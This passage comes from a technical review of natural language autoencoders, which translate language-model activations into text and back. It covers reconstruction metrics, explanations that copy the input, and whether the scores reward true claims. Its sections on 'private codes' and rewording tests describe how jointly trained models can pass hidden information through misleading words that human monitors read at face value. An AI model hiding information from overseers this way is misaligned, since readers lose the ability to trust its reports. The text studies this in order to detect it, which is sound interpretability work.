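An explanation that would have been very unlikely after the warm start must improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing set $\beta$ to 0.01. Even with these restraints, writing quality declines steadily over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues actually use the logarithm of the error in the reward. Informal tests without the logarithm gave much better writing at the same FVE, so the score leaves a lot about the text undetermined.

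### Direction without length

The usual score for an NLA is the similarity between two vectors and not the loss after a splice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 before comparing them. For two vectors of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$

so the NLA learns only the direction of the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write the reward for the released open-model NLAs as $-2(1 - \cos\theta)$, which runs from 0 for the right direction to −4 for the opposite one.

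Cosine similarity looks higher than FVE because activations are similar to one another. Suppose the mean of the scaled activations has length 0.8. Their average squared distance from this mean is then $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.10, which gives an FVE of $1 - 0.10/0.36$, or 0.72. The mean carries no information about the particular input and has an FVE of 0, but its average cosine with the activations is 0.8. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes an independently developed version of the method, reports a cosine of about 0.8. We can't tell from that figure alone how much better the explanation does than a constant vector.

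A splice needs a length as well as a direction, and has to borrow it from the original activation:

$\tilde{h} = \|h\| \, \dfrac{\hat{h}}{\|\hat{h}\|}$

The length matters because later layers add their outputs to this vector. If the reconstruction had the right direction but half the length, the next layer would normalize it and produce its usual output. Adding that output to a vector half as long would change the vector's direction about twice as much as usual. Gemma-3-27B has rare activations that are far longer than the rest, and a standard length would be badly wrong for them. The borrowed length is only one number per position, but a reader could not get it from the explanation.

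The effect of such a splice on the loss is hard to predict, because errors of equal size can affect it very differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do something similar when they insert a reconstruction at one token, with the same length as the original activation, but their purpose is to test whether an edited explanation changes what the model writes. EleutherAI's experiment remains the clearest example of splicing with verbal explanations and measuring the effect on next-token predictions. Running an NLA on the same amount of text would require explaining 6,400 activations, far fewer than the million explanations that Bazzani and Mossing generated in a single training run. Compute is therefore no obstacle to reporting a loss increase, at least for the smaller models.

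### Explanations that quote the input

An activation depends only on the text up to its position and on the layers below it, and the reconstructor starts with a copy of those layers. If the explanation repeated the original text word for word, the copied layers could recompute the activation. The FVE would be close to 1 and the loss increase close to zero, but the reader would learn only the target model's input, not how the model represented it.

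Chalnev thinks the pressure towards this is especially strong when the reconstructor is a fine-tuned copy of the target, because training then rewards any text that puts the copy into a similar state. In one of Chalnev's examples, the original text is a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the explanation describes Sarah giving away marbles. The explanation reads more like a guess at the text than a description of what the model was doing with it.

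A related problem affects activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Much of their training consists of predicting the words near an activation, so they can often answer by working out those words and paraphrasing them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language.

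A verbalizer can't copy the input directly, because it sees only the activation and has to infer the words from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and that they train on activations from longer texts, so an explanation can't quote the whole text. They still find some sentences quoted verbatim. The warm start may encourage this, because the instructions to Claude invite it to include examples from the text and require it to describe the very end of the passage.

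The limit on length offers less protection than it seems to, because a few words go a long way. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation at all, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They compared it with an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at the last 12 positions. That NLA had an FVE of about 0.8, and its explanations repeated on average 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. If the 12-token reconstructor counts as zero, the NLA's score falls from about 80% to

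$\dfrac{0.80 - 0.64}{1 - 0.64} \approx 44\%$

A reconstructor trained on the last 100 tokens would presumably be even harder to beat. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major problem so far, because this NLA did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests.

Dingeto made a similar comparison for a released NLA of Qwen2.5-7B and got a much more favourable result. On a scale where a mismatched activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1, the explanations scored 0.84 and the raw input text only 0.27. But the reconstructor had been trained on explanations, never on raw text. Dingeto thinks this explains only part of the gap. The 12-token result suggests that it could explain much of it, though the models and scores differ. A fair text-only baseline needs a reconstructor trained on raw text.

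There is better evidence that verbalizers do more than copy. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question they tried, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA explanations than when it read the text itself. Explanations that only repeated parts of the text shouldn't have this advantage. Tests of this kind are needed because many benchmark tasks for verbalizers can be solved without any access to the target's internals, according to Dingeto's summary of *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

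An even cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four models. Each version hints at its own secret word but never says it. They gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original's at the same position. The verbalizer could name the secret word for most versions, often from positions where the text was identical for all of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, further training raised the share of explanations that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven versions left out of the training, while words belonging to other versions mostly stayed below 2%.

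The text can't account for that result, so the verbalizer must be using information from the activations. But the experiment doesn't show what produces the reconstruction score. A verbalizer may describe the activation well while the reconstructor relies mostly on a few quoted words.

### What the copied weights already know

The reconstructor can also add information that the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation of an activation from the MIT licence quotes the words just before "sell" but not "sell" itself. A reconstructor copied from a model that has memorised the licence may produce an activation that already favours "sell" as the next word. After the splice, the target would then predict "sell" correctly.

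With an SAE, such a detail would almost certainly have come through the code. In this example, the quoted words do determine the answer, but only for a reader with the information stored in the target and several layers of its computation. The reconstructor has both, so the explanation is enough for it but leaves out information a person would need.

The verbalizer has the same knowledge, so if it can guess the input from the activation, it can also reason about that input and report a conclusion that the target hadn't reached. In Chalnev's example, the activation comes from the middle of a calculation, and the verbalizer might solve the problem itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could make inferences beyond what the activation encodes. A reconstructor with the same tendencies could then follow the same reasoning and produce a good reconstruction, which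 would seem to confirm the explanation.

One test for such effects is to use an NLA on a fine-tuned version of its target, since the copied weights lack whatever the fine-tuning added. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran this test on the secret-word models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word but only by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 0.08 to 0.12 on both. The two Gemma models showed no significant loss. The Llama result would be expected if the NLA relied on the target's own knowledge, but the verbalizer may also have handled unfamiliar activations poorly. Telling these explanations apart would require replacing the reconstructor alone.

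Chalnev suggested replacing the copied reconstructor with a generative model of activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) have since built a similar system, Flow-NLA, described in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. It models the whole range of activations compatible with an explanation instead of a single best guess. This can separate two explanations that a single guess would reward equally because they fit the same activation on average, even though they differ in which other activations they allow. Flow-NLA slowed the growth of false claims and clumsy writing during training. But a generative model can contain information of its own, so this change alone doesn't guarantee that everything in the reconstruction comes from the text.

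### Private codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor in an NLA train together, so words could take on meanings that only these two models use. If the verbalizer happens to write "market" for a certain kind of activation, the reconstructor can learn to produce that kind of activation from "market", whether or not the input text mentions a market. The word then carries information between the two models, while a reader assumes it has its ordinary meaning.

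Dingeto looked for such codes in a setting where the truth is known exactly. He trained small transformers, with 8 layers and 256 numbers per activation, on 120,000 stories made from templates. Each story has a name, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. He recorded the activation after the object but before the activity, so it can't contain the activity or the ending. An NLA then described the story from that activation.

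One story was about Mia in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation placed Mia at the market with a mirror, included her going on to paint, and scored 0.94. Dingeto changed one word at a time to see whether the reconstruction depended on it. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14, while changing "Mia", the correct name, lowered it by only 0.01. The activation came from a point before the story mentioned any activity, so "paint" couldn't have described one, yet the reconstructor relied on it more than on the other words tested.

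Codes appeared in all five standard runs, across this story setting and a similar one about a marketplace. But a false word can also help the reconstruction through ordinary associations. If a text is about Korean history and the explanation names the wrong king, any reader can still infer the topic from the name. To separate the two cases, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the NLA's explanations. This reconstructor should still respond to ordinary associations but not to a private code.

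With the original reconstructor, 53–89% of the words in the coded slots affected the reconstruction, compared with only 8–23% with the independent one. Overall scores fell by 0.17 to 0.38. The independent reconstructor still relied on true words, which it would have done less if it were simply worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions with different phrasing and word order, gave nearly the same results. Dingeto also trained target models to keep the chosen facts easy to read from their activations. With these models, no codes appeared and the two reconstructors' scores differed by only about 0.003.

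This is strong evidence that joint training can produce private codes, but weaker evidence that the released NLAs have them. Dingeto's models are tiny, and their explanations fill every slot in a fixed template, including slots for facts that the activation can't contain, which leaves those slots free for other uses. In Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the verbalizer stated, although only 6% of them were true. Private codes could explain this, but so could false words that convey the right topic.

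### Does the text survive rewording?

If an NLA hides information in the wording or formatting of its explanations, rewording or reformatting them should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. They concluded there was little evidence of hidden messages.

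Dingeto made similar changes to explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA:

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The score depends mostly on the general meaning of the content words, as it should if the reconstructor reads the text as ordinary English. Shuffling lowers the score a lot, but it also makes a text much harder for people to understand, so the drop isn't a sign of a private code.

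In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that rewording explanations changed their reconstructions very little, although he had expected the explanations to carry information in a private dialect. He had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which took no part in the autoencoder's training, rewrite explanations of activations from 60 conversations while keeping every claim. He then measured the angle between the reconstructions before and after rewriting, as a share of the angle between the original reconstruction and one from another conversation's explanation. The median was 2.1%, compared with 15.2% when the words were shuffled. Matching the reconstruction against 40 candidate activations found the right one about 92% of the time, both before and after rewriting.

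Authorship still had a small effect. When Denamganaï compared changes of similar extent, the outside model's rewrites did somewhat more damage than substitutions the verbalizer had ranked as likely (p = 0.041). About 5% of the rewrites turned the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way to that of another conversation, and nothing in the wording distinguished them from the rest. The outside model shares its original training with both halves of the NLA, so rewrites by an unrelated model would have been a harder test.

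These experiments on released NLAs make a code in phrasing or formatting unlikely, but they can't rule out the kind that Dingeto found. A faithful paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still contains "market", so the paraphrase and the translation into French preserve a code that consists of a false claim. Denamganaï's rewrites also kept every claim, true or false. His result is compatible with Dingeto's because they tested for different things.

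Some other rewrites by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to testing false content. When they removed contradictory claims to make explanations more coherent, the FVE fell substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. They attribute the drop to lost information, which is reasonable, since contradictory claims may express several guesses. But these claims can't all be true, so a reader who believed them would not get the information they carry.

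In a claim-by-claim audit, Dingeto found that changing one specific claim seldom affected the reconstruction noticeably. This is one reason to doubt that codes in single false details play a large part in the released Qwen NLA, since the audit would have revealed a code that depended on single words. It might have missed a code spread over many false details.

### Controls for a copied reconstructor

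Replacing the reconstructor can test whether the explanations contain a private code, or how much of the score depended on the target's own layers. A new reconstructor trained on the verbalizer's own explanations cannot reliably detect a private code, because it can learn the code from them. It can still measure that dependence on the target's layers if it starts from an unrelated model.

| New reconstructor starts from | It trains on | What the swap removes |
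|---|---|---|
| The target | Descriptions by other writers | Private codes |
| An unrelated model | The verbalizer's explanations | Computation copied from the target |
| An unrelated model | Descriptions by other writers | Both |

None of these removes general knowledge, because an unrelated language model has probably memorised the MIT licence too. A model too small to know the licence might also read the explanations badly. As in Dingeto's experiment, researchers should check that the new reconstructor still responds to true claims before treating a lower score as evidence of a code.

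Descriptions by other writers are easy to get in a toy world, where a program can generate them from the facts. For a real model, the obvious source is the summaries from the warm start, which are also a useful baseline because their writer saw the text but not the activation. One could train one reconstructor on such summaries, at the same length as the NLA's explanations, and another on an equal number of tokens quoted from the end of the input. Only the amount by which the NLA's score exceeded both reconstructors' scores would be evidence that its explanations convey something about the activation that a summary or quotation doesn't.

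Paraphrase tests take little enough compute to run on every NLA. They would be more informative if the results included the distribution of damage and not only its median, since 5% of rewrites did so much harm. To test for codes in false content, one can replace false details with other false details on the same theme, such as one wrong king with another. A reader learns equally little from either, so the reconstruction should hardly change. If it changes a lot, the particular false detail was carrying information.

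The simplest control for a splice is to give the reconstructor an explanation of an unrelated passage and scale its output to the original activation's length. The resulting loss shows how well the model performs with the copied weights and the original length but no relevant explanation, and it is a better baseline than the loss from ablating the activation. Repeating the splice with the average activation length instead would show how much using the original length contributes.

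## Whether good reconstruction means the claims are true

An explanation can contain false sentences even if it is in plain English, uses no private codes, and is detailed enough to rebuild most of an activation. The reconstruction score covers the whole text, but a reader usually wants to know whether to believe a particular sentence. In 2026 several researchers tested how much the score supports individual sentences by deleting claims, changing them, and counting the false ones over the course of training.

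"True" here means descriptively faithful. Nearly all of the evidence concerns claims about the text the model has read, because those are the only claims anyone can check directly. It is little help in judging claims about the model's plans or motives.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Suppose an explanation says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Šekrst and Geld call the part about the words an identifying clause and the part about what the activation does a characterizing clause. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. In that case, deleting the characterizing clause or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class wouldn't change the score. An experimenter could tell these versions apart by altering the activation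 and watching the output, because they predict different behaviour.

This is a limiting case, since most clauses probably move the reconstruction at least a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score then depends only on where a clause moves it. The score rises if the clause brings the reconstruction closer to the activation and falls if the clause moves it further away, whether or not the clause is true.

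A true statement can also be uninformative about the computation. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a Claude model represents Texas before it answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first describes how the model reached Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, the two would score equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example is idealised, because a real activation contains much more than Texas.

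The argument that a high reconstruction score is compatible with false claims is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often the two occur together. If true descriptions nearly always reconstructed activations better than false ones, the score would still be a good guide in practice to whether a description is true.

### The case for the score

The best evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims and judge each one. Then they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones.

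So the score is somewhat related to truth, but the trends were noisy on individual transcripts, and the paper describes the reconstructor as "only a weak per-claim verifier". Other signs may be as useful to a reader. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once.

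Šekrst and Geld think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, not to whether it is true. If it responded to truth, they argue, a false claim should have the same effect whether or not it was related to the text. True claims do better because they are, on average, the closest. This seems the better reading of the results, but if true claims are closest on average, closeness is a rough sign of truth, which gives the opposing view some support.

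A false claim may still improve reconstruction if it is close to the truth. In one example, the explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. The wrong title still conveys the topic, so a verbalizer that can't read the exact source from the activation may get a better reconstruction score by guessing a likely source than by leaving it out.

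That would help explain why training doesn't remove false claims. If these claims didn't help reconstruction, we would expect the verbalizer to use its limited space for something else, and the rate of false claims to fall during training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat.

Deleting a claim is also an imprecise test, because it removes the topic along with the detail. Without the sentence about the annals, the reconstructor no longer receives the mention of Korean history or the wrong title. A more precise test changes only the detail.

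### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto ran this sharper test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose explanations averaged 0.84 on his scale from 0 (mismatched) to 1 (perfect). One language model picked out the specific claims that seemed most important in each explanation, and another changed one of them to a false alternative. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this change lowers the score by more than a set threshold. Despite the high average, very few of the 1,517 claims were grounded:

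| Drop in score required | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The result depends heavily on careful editing. The editing model in the main audit changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time. A different model did so 68.4% of the time and often rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

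Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the method detected only 28% of cases in a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode. If it were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%. Even with this rough correction, more than nine in ten claims would still lack support from the score.

An ungrounded claim may still be true. The score provides no evidence either way, because it would have been about the same with a different claim in its place.

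One reason is that the activation seems to contain few of these details. Dingeto trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read information from activations. After correction for chance, their accuracy on an activation from a single position was about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the general meaning of the text. Averaging activations over many positions raised accuracy on general meaning to about 50%. A more powerful method might find more details, but the verbalizer is probably guessing many of them from the topic.

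Dingeto tried two methods of training the verbalizer to make grounded claims. Both improved the measure used in training but not the results of the separate audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the training measure counted. Choosing the most truthful of five sampled explanations only reduced the share of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%, so there were few truthful explanations to choose from.

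Even when an activation contains a detail, a false claim about it can barely lower the score. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep certain words easy to read from its activations. He then replaced a correct word in an explanation with one that didn't occur in the text. A random replacement lowered the score by 0.173, but the least damaging replacement lowered it by only 0.022. Anyone who can run the reconstructor can therefore search for a false word that has little effect on the score.

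### Right activation, wrong claim

Denamganaï separates two tasks that a good explanation might be expected to do: identification, which is picking out the right activation from among others, and discrimination, which is favouring a true account of an activation over a false one. NLA training compares each reconstruction with one target activation and does not require the explanation to rule out a competing account, so he expected NLAs to be much better at identification than at discrimination.

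He tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor to choose between candidate explanations. For an activation $h$, it chooses the candidate $c$ with the higher score $\cos(R(c), h)$, where $R(c)$ is the reconstruction from $c$. In the identification test, he compared the NLA's explanation of each of 40 conversations with explanations of eight other conversations. The NLA's explanation of the conversation being tested scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

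For the discrimination test, an outside model wrote rival explanations that changed a single claim and kept the style and nearly all the wording. One rival changed a user asking about trademark compliance to one asking about copyright compliance and left the other eight claims the same. The original explanation beat these rivals only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with chance.

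With 40 activations to choose from, the reconstructor matched rival explanations to the correct activation 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original explanations. An explanation can therefore contain a false claim and still identify its activation almost as well as the original does.

The angles show why the false claim makes so little difference. The original reconstruction is typically about 22 degrees away from the activation. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but nearly at right angles to the error that is already there. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

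$\cos\theta = \cos 22° \times \cos 1.6°$

which gives $\theta \approx 22.06°$. Denamganaï measured the same average increase, 0.06 degrees, for rivals with one false claim. An explanation of another conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim did.

The score may still contain a weak signal of truth. Six ways of mechanically swapping a word, without making sure that the claim became false, gave results between 48.0% and 50.9%. The rivals' 60.2% is higher than any of these, although the intervals overlap.

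This test favours the NLA in one respect, because it compares the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But it may be unfair to the NLA in another, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true, which he says he can't verify. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the checkable claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where there is no reason to expect the original to score higher.

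The effect could be large. Suppose that only a quarter of the changed claims were originally true, and that the score chose at random between two false claims. The score would then have to favor the true claim in about 91% of the remaining comparisons to produce an overall rate of 60.2%. The one-quarter figure is hypothetical, but the example shows that we can't tell from this experiment how well the score discriminates when the original claim is true. Repeating the experiment using only original claims that have been verified as true would answer that question.

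Dingeto's audit also mixes true and false claims, but this affects its conclusion less. If a quarter of the audited claims were true, roughly as in his separate sample, and all the grounded claims were true, about 8% of the true claims would be grounded at the middle threshold, so most true claims would still have no detectable support.

### More accurate reconstructions, less accurate text

If reconstruction rewarded truth, explanations should become more accurate as an NLA trains. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and found the opposite. A separate language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. Assertion risk is the share of these claims that the text either contradicts or doesn't support. Lek and colleagues combined it with the number of writing defects in an index,

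$I(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\dfrac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \dfrac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$

where $R$ is the assertion risk, $D$ is the number of defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. The correlation between this index and the FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations are weaker evidence about false claims than they appear, because half of the index measures clumsy writing. Any two quantities that rise during training will also be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. But assertion risk, taken alone, did rise, by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate in Claude NLAs, and the difference may come from the models or the judges. Neither study found the decline one would expect if better reconstruction made claims more accurate.

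The explanations also became more useful. Lek and colleagues had a judge answer a question about a text, using either that text's explanation or one for a similar text with a different answer. The correct answer's log-probability was higher with the right explanation than with the wrong one, and this gap grew from about 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats. It grew mostly because the wrong explanation misled the judge more, though the right one also helped more.

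An explanation can become more useful and less accurate at the same time. In one example, the source text gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as his real name. The explanation included several other "real" names, all wrong, but it still showed that the passage was revealing somebody's real name, which helps a lot in predicting what comes next. Four NLAs that Anthropic released had assertion risks between 76% and 93%, but a judge reading only their explanations could pick the true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time.

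A claim in an explanation can be true of the activation even when the text doesn't support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. The explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply, although little in the message suggested it. A comparison with the text would probably count this description as unsupported, but it pointed to a real fault in the training data, where the researchers later found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. Assertion risk could therefore overstate how much an NLA gets wrong about the model, though this hardly excuses invented names and quotations.

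According to Denamganaï's summary, Zhang and Turner warm-started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on sensible descriptions and another on deliberately implausible ones. After full training, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Two NLAs can thus reconstruct almost equally well even when the share of plausible claims is about ten times higher in one than in the other.

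Reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to 0.7% in the implausible NLA, but lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary one. Both NLAs ended up making mostly false claims, so the experiment can't show whether a mostly truthful NLA would have reconstructed better than either. It does show that the accuracy of the text after training for reconstruction can depend largely on the NLA's starting point.

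### What squared error can't reward

The standard objective also fails to reward some true information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ or down $(0,-1)$. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, so it is informative.

For an activation $h$ and a reconstruction $u$, both of length 1, the squared error is $2 - 2\,h \cdot u$. If $\mu$ is the mean of the activations that are compatible with the explanation, the average error is $2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$. The best reconstruction points in the same direction as $\mu$, so the lowest possible average error is

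$2 - 2\|\mu\|$

Without an explanation, the four directions average to zero, so the error is 2. With the explanation "horizontal", right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for the information because the best single guess depends only on the mean.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation:

$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \quad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$

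where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the explanation can help it decide between candidates that the noisy copy leaves open. Suppose that the true direction is right, the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy is $(0.55, 0.5)$ after rescaling. Right and up are then about equally plausible. The best estimate without an explanation is about $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate moves to $(0.91, 0)$ and the error falls to about 0.008.

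The amount of noise matters. With almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation and the explanation is unnecessary. With nothing but noise, the reconstructor is back to guessing the mean. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error in predicting the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, over a wide range of noise levels:

$R = -\dfrac{1}{2}\displaystyle\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}\|^2 \, d\lambda, \quad \lambda = \ln\dfrac{a_t^2}{b_t^2}$

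In the four-direction example, "horizontal" improves this reward by about $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats), the information gained by ruling out two of four equally likely options.

Lek and colleagues trained both versions for the same three models and chose the most useful late checkpoint of each:

| Target model | Assertion risk, standard | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
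|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

In the classification tasks, a judge uses the explanation to infer properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense. With Flow-NLA, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same and the explanations contained fewer false claims, but they were slightly worse for predicting the target's behaviour in two of the three models.

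This is an improvement, but most of the checkable claims still lacked support. The four-direction example explains why squared error can leave true information unrewarded, but it doesn't explain why false claims should become rarer. The new reconstructor still learns from whatever the verbalizer writes, so it can learn to extract useful information from a wrong name. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may reward unsupported wording, and they caution that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

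### When longer training hurts

Researchers who use NLAs to audit a model may care less about individual details than about whether the text reveals something important. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities of this kind over 500 rounds of training, in 12 runs with four different designs. Everything they measured improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some abilities kept improving, while others plateaued or declined.

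One test had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge then checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formulas. Performance on this test peaked early and then fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. The same happened when the task was to infer the period in which a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about methods and periods may not help reconstruction enough. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so text that helps reconstruction more may take its place.

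Performance at inferring the age of a blog's author stayed flat after round 100, perhaps because the activations contain little information about age. For most of their training, NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had been trained to hide, so stopping every NLA early would lose some of that improvement.

Bazzani and Mossing trained three finished NLAs for 50 more rounds, using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only ability that clearly worsened was detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

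Using the accuracy reward from the start made the explanations vague. For an announcement by a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA invented connections with Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which is more accurate but less informative. An NLA can reduce its risk of false claims just by making claims that are true of more texts, so informativeness should be measured alongside accuracy.

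The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state didn't affect the score. Greater accuracy in other claims doesn't guarantee that these became more reliable.

### Would the loss catch a false claim?

All these audits compare vectors or check claims against text. One could instead splice in the reconstructions from a true and a false version of an explanation and compare how they affect the model's predictions. Nobody appears to have run this test, so what follows is inference from the other results.

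The loss depends on an explanation only through the reconstruction, so no measure taken after the splice can detect a false claim that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If a false claim moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, about 7% of the existing 22-degree error, the result depends on how sensitive the model is to that direction. If the model were equally sensitive in all directions and the movement were at right angles to the error, the formula for small errors predicts that KL divergence would rise by only about 0.5%. If the model were 100 times as sensitive in the direction of the movement, the rise would be about 50%. An error of 22 degrees is too large for the formula to be precise, but the comparison shows that the loss could in principle detect claims that cosine similarity misses.

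The splice test would most likely detect errors in claims about what comes next. If a conversation is about to use the word "trademark", an explanation that says "copyright" might visibly lower the probability of the right word. Dingeto has some evidence on how often missed details become relevant to the output. For 316 false claims, he applied the model's own output step to each layer and checked whether the correct detail was among the top 50 words. It was there 0.6% of the time at the layer that the NLA reads, and 10.1% of the time at a late layer. Perhaps a tenth of the missing details therefore matter to the next word. A splice at one position may detect even fewer, because later layers can fetch a detail from other tokens.

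The splicing test would probably miss false claims about information that the model stores but doesn't use. When Dingeto altered the activations that he had trained Pythia-160M to keep readable, the model's behaviour barely changed. The loss also wouldn't reveal a private code that produces the right activation from the wrong words, or a false account of the model's motives that leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

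A simple, direct test would be to change claims known to be true into false alternatives, splice in the reconstructions from both versions, and compare the KL divergence at that position and later ones. The test should also include true paraphrases, since they disturbed the reconstruction far more than false claims did in Denamganaï's experiment. If the paraphrases also raised the KL divergence more, a score based on the loss would still penalise unfamiliar wording more than falsehood.

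## Other tests of faithfulness

A splice can't detect a false sentence that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But an explanation often implies how the model would behave under other conditions, which researchers can test. They can edit the explanation and see whether the model's output changes to match, or swap activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. They can also have a reader use the explanation to predict the model's answers to altered prompts, or try an explainer on a model in which they have planted a secret.

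### Editing the explanation

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a general method of encoding an activation into a readable form, changing part of the encoding, decoding it, and running the rest of the model on the result. In the paper's illustration, a model that normally completes "My favorite color is" with "blue" answers "red" after the edit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the rabbit couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If the model had already planned this rhyme at the line break, as the NLA's explanation suggested, changing the rhyme in the explanation should change the poem. The experiment had four steps:

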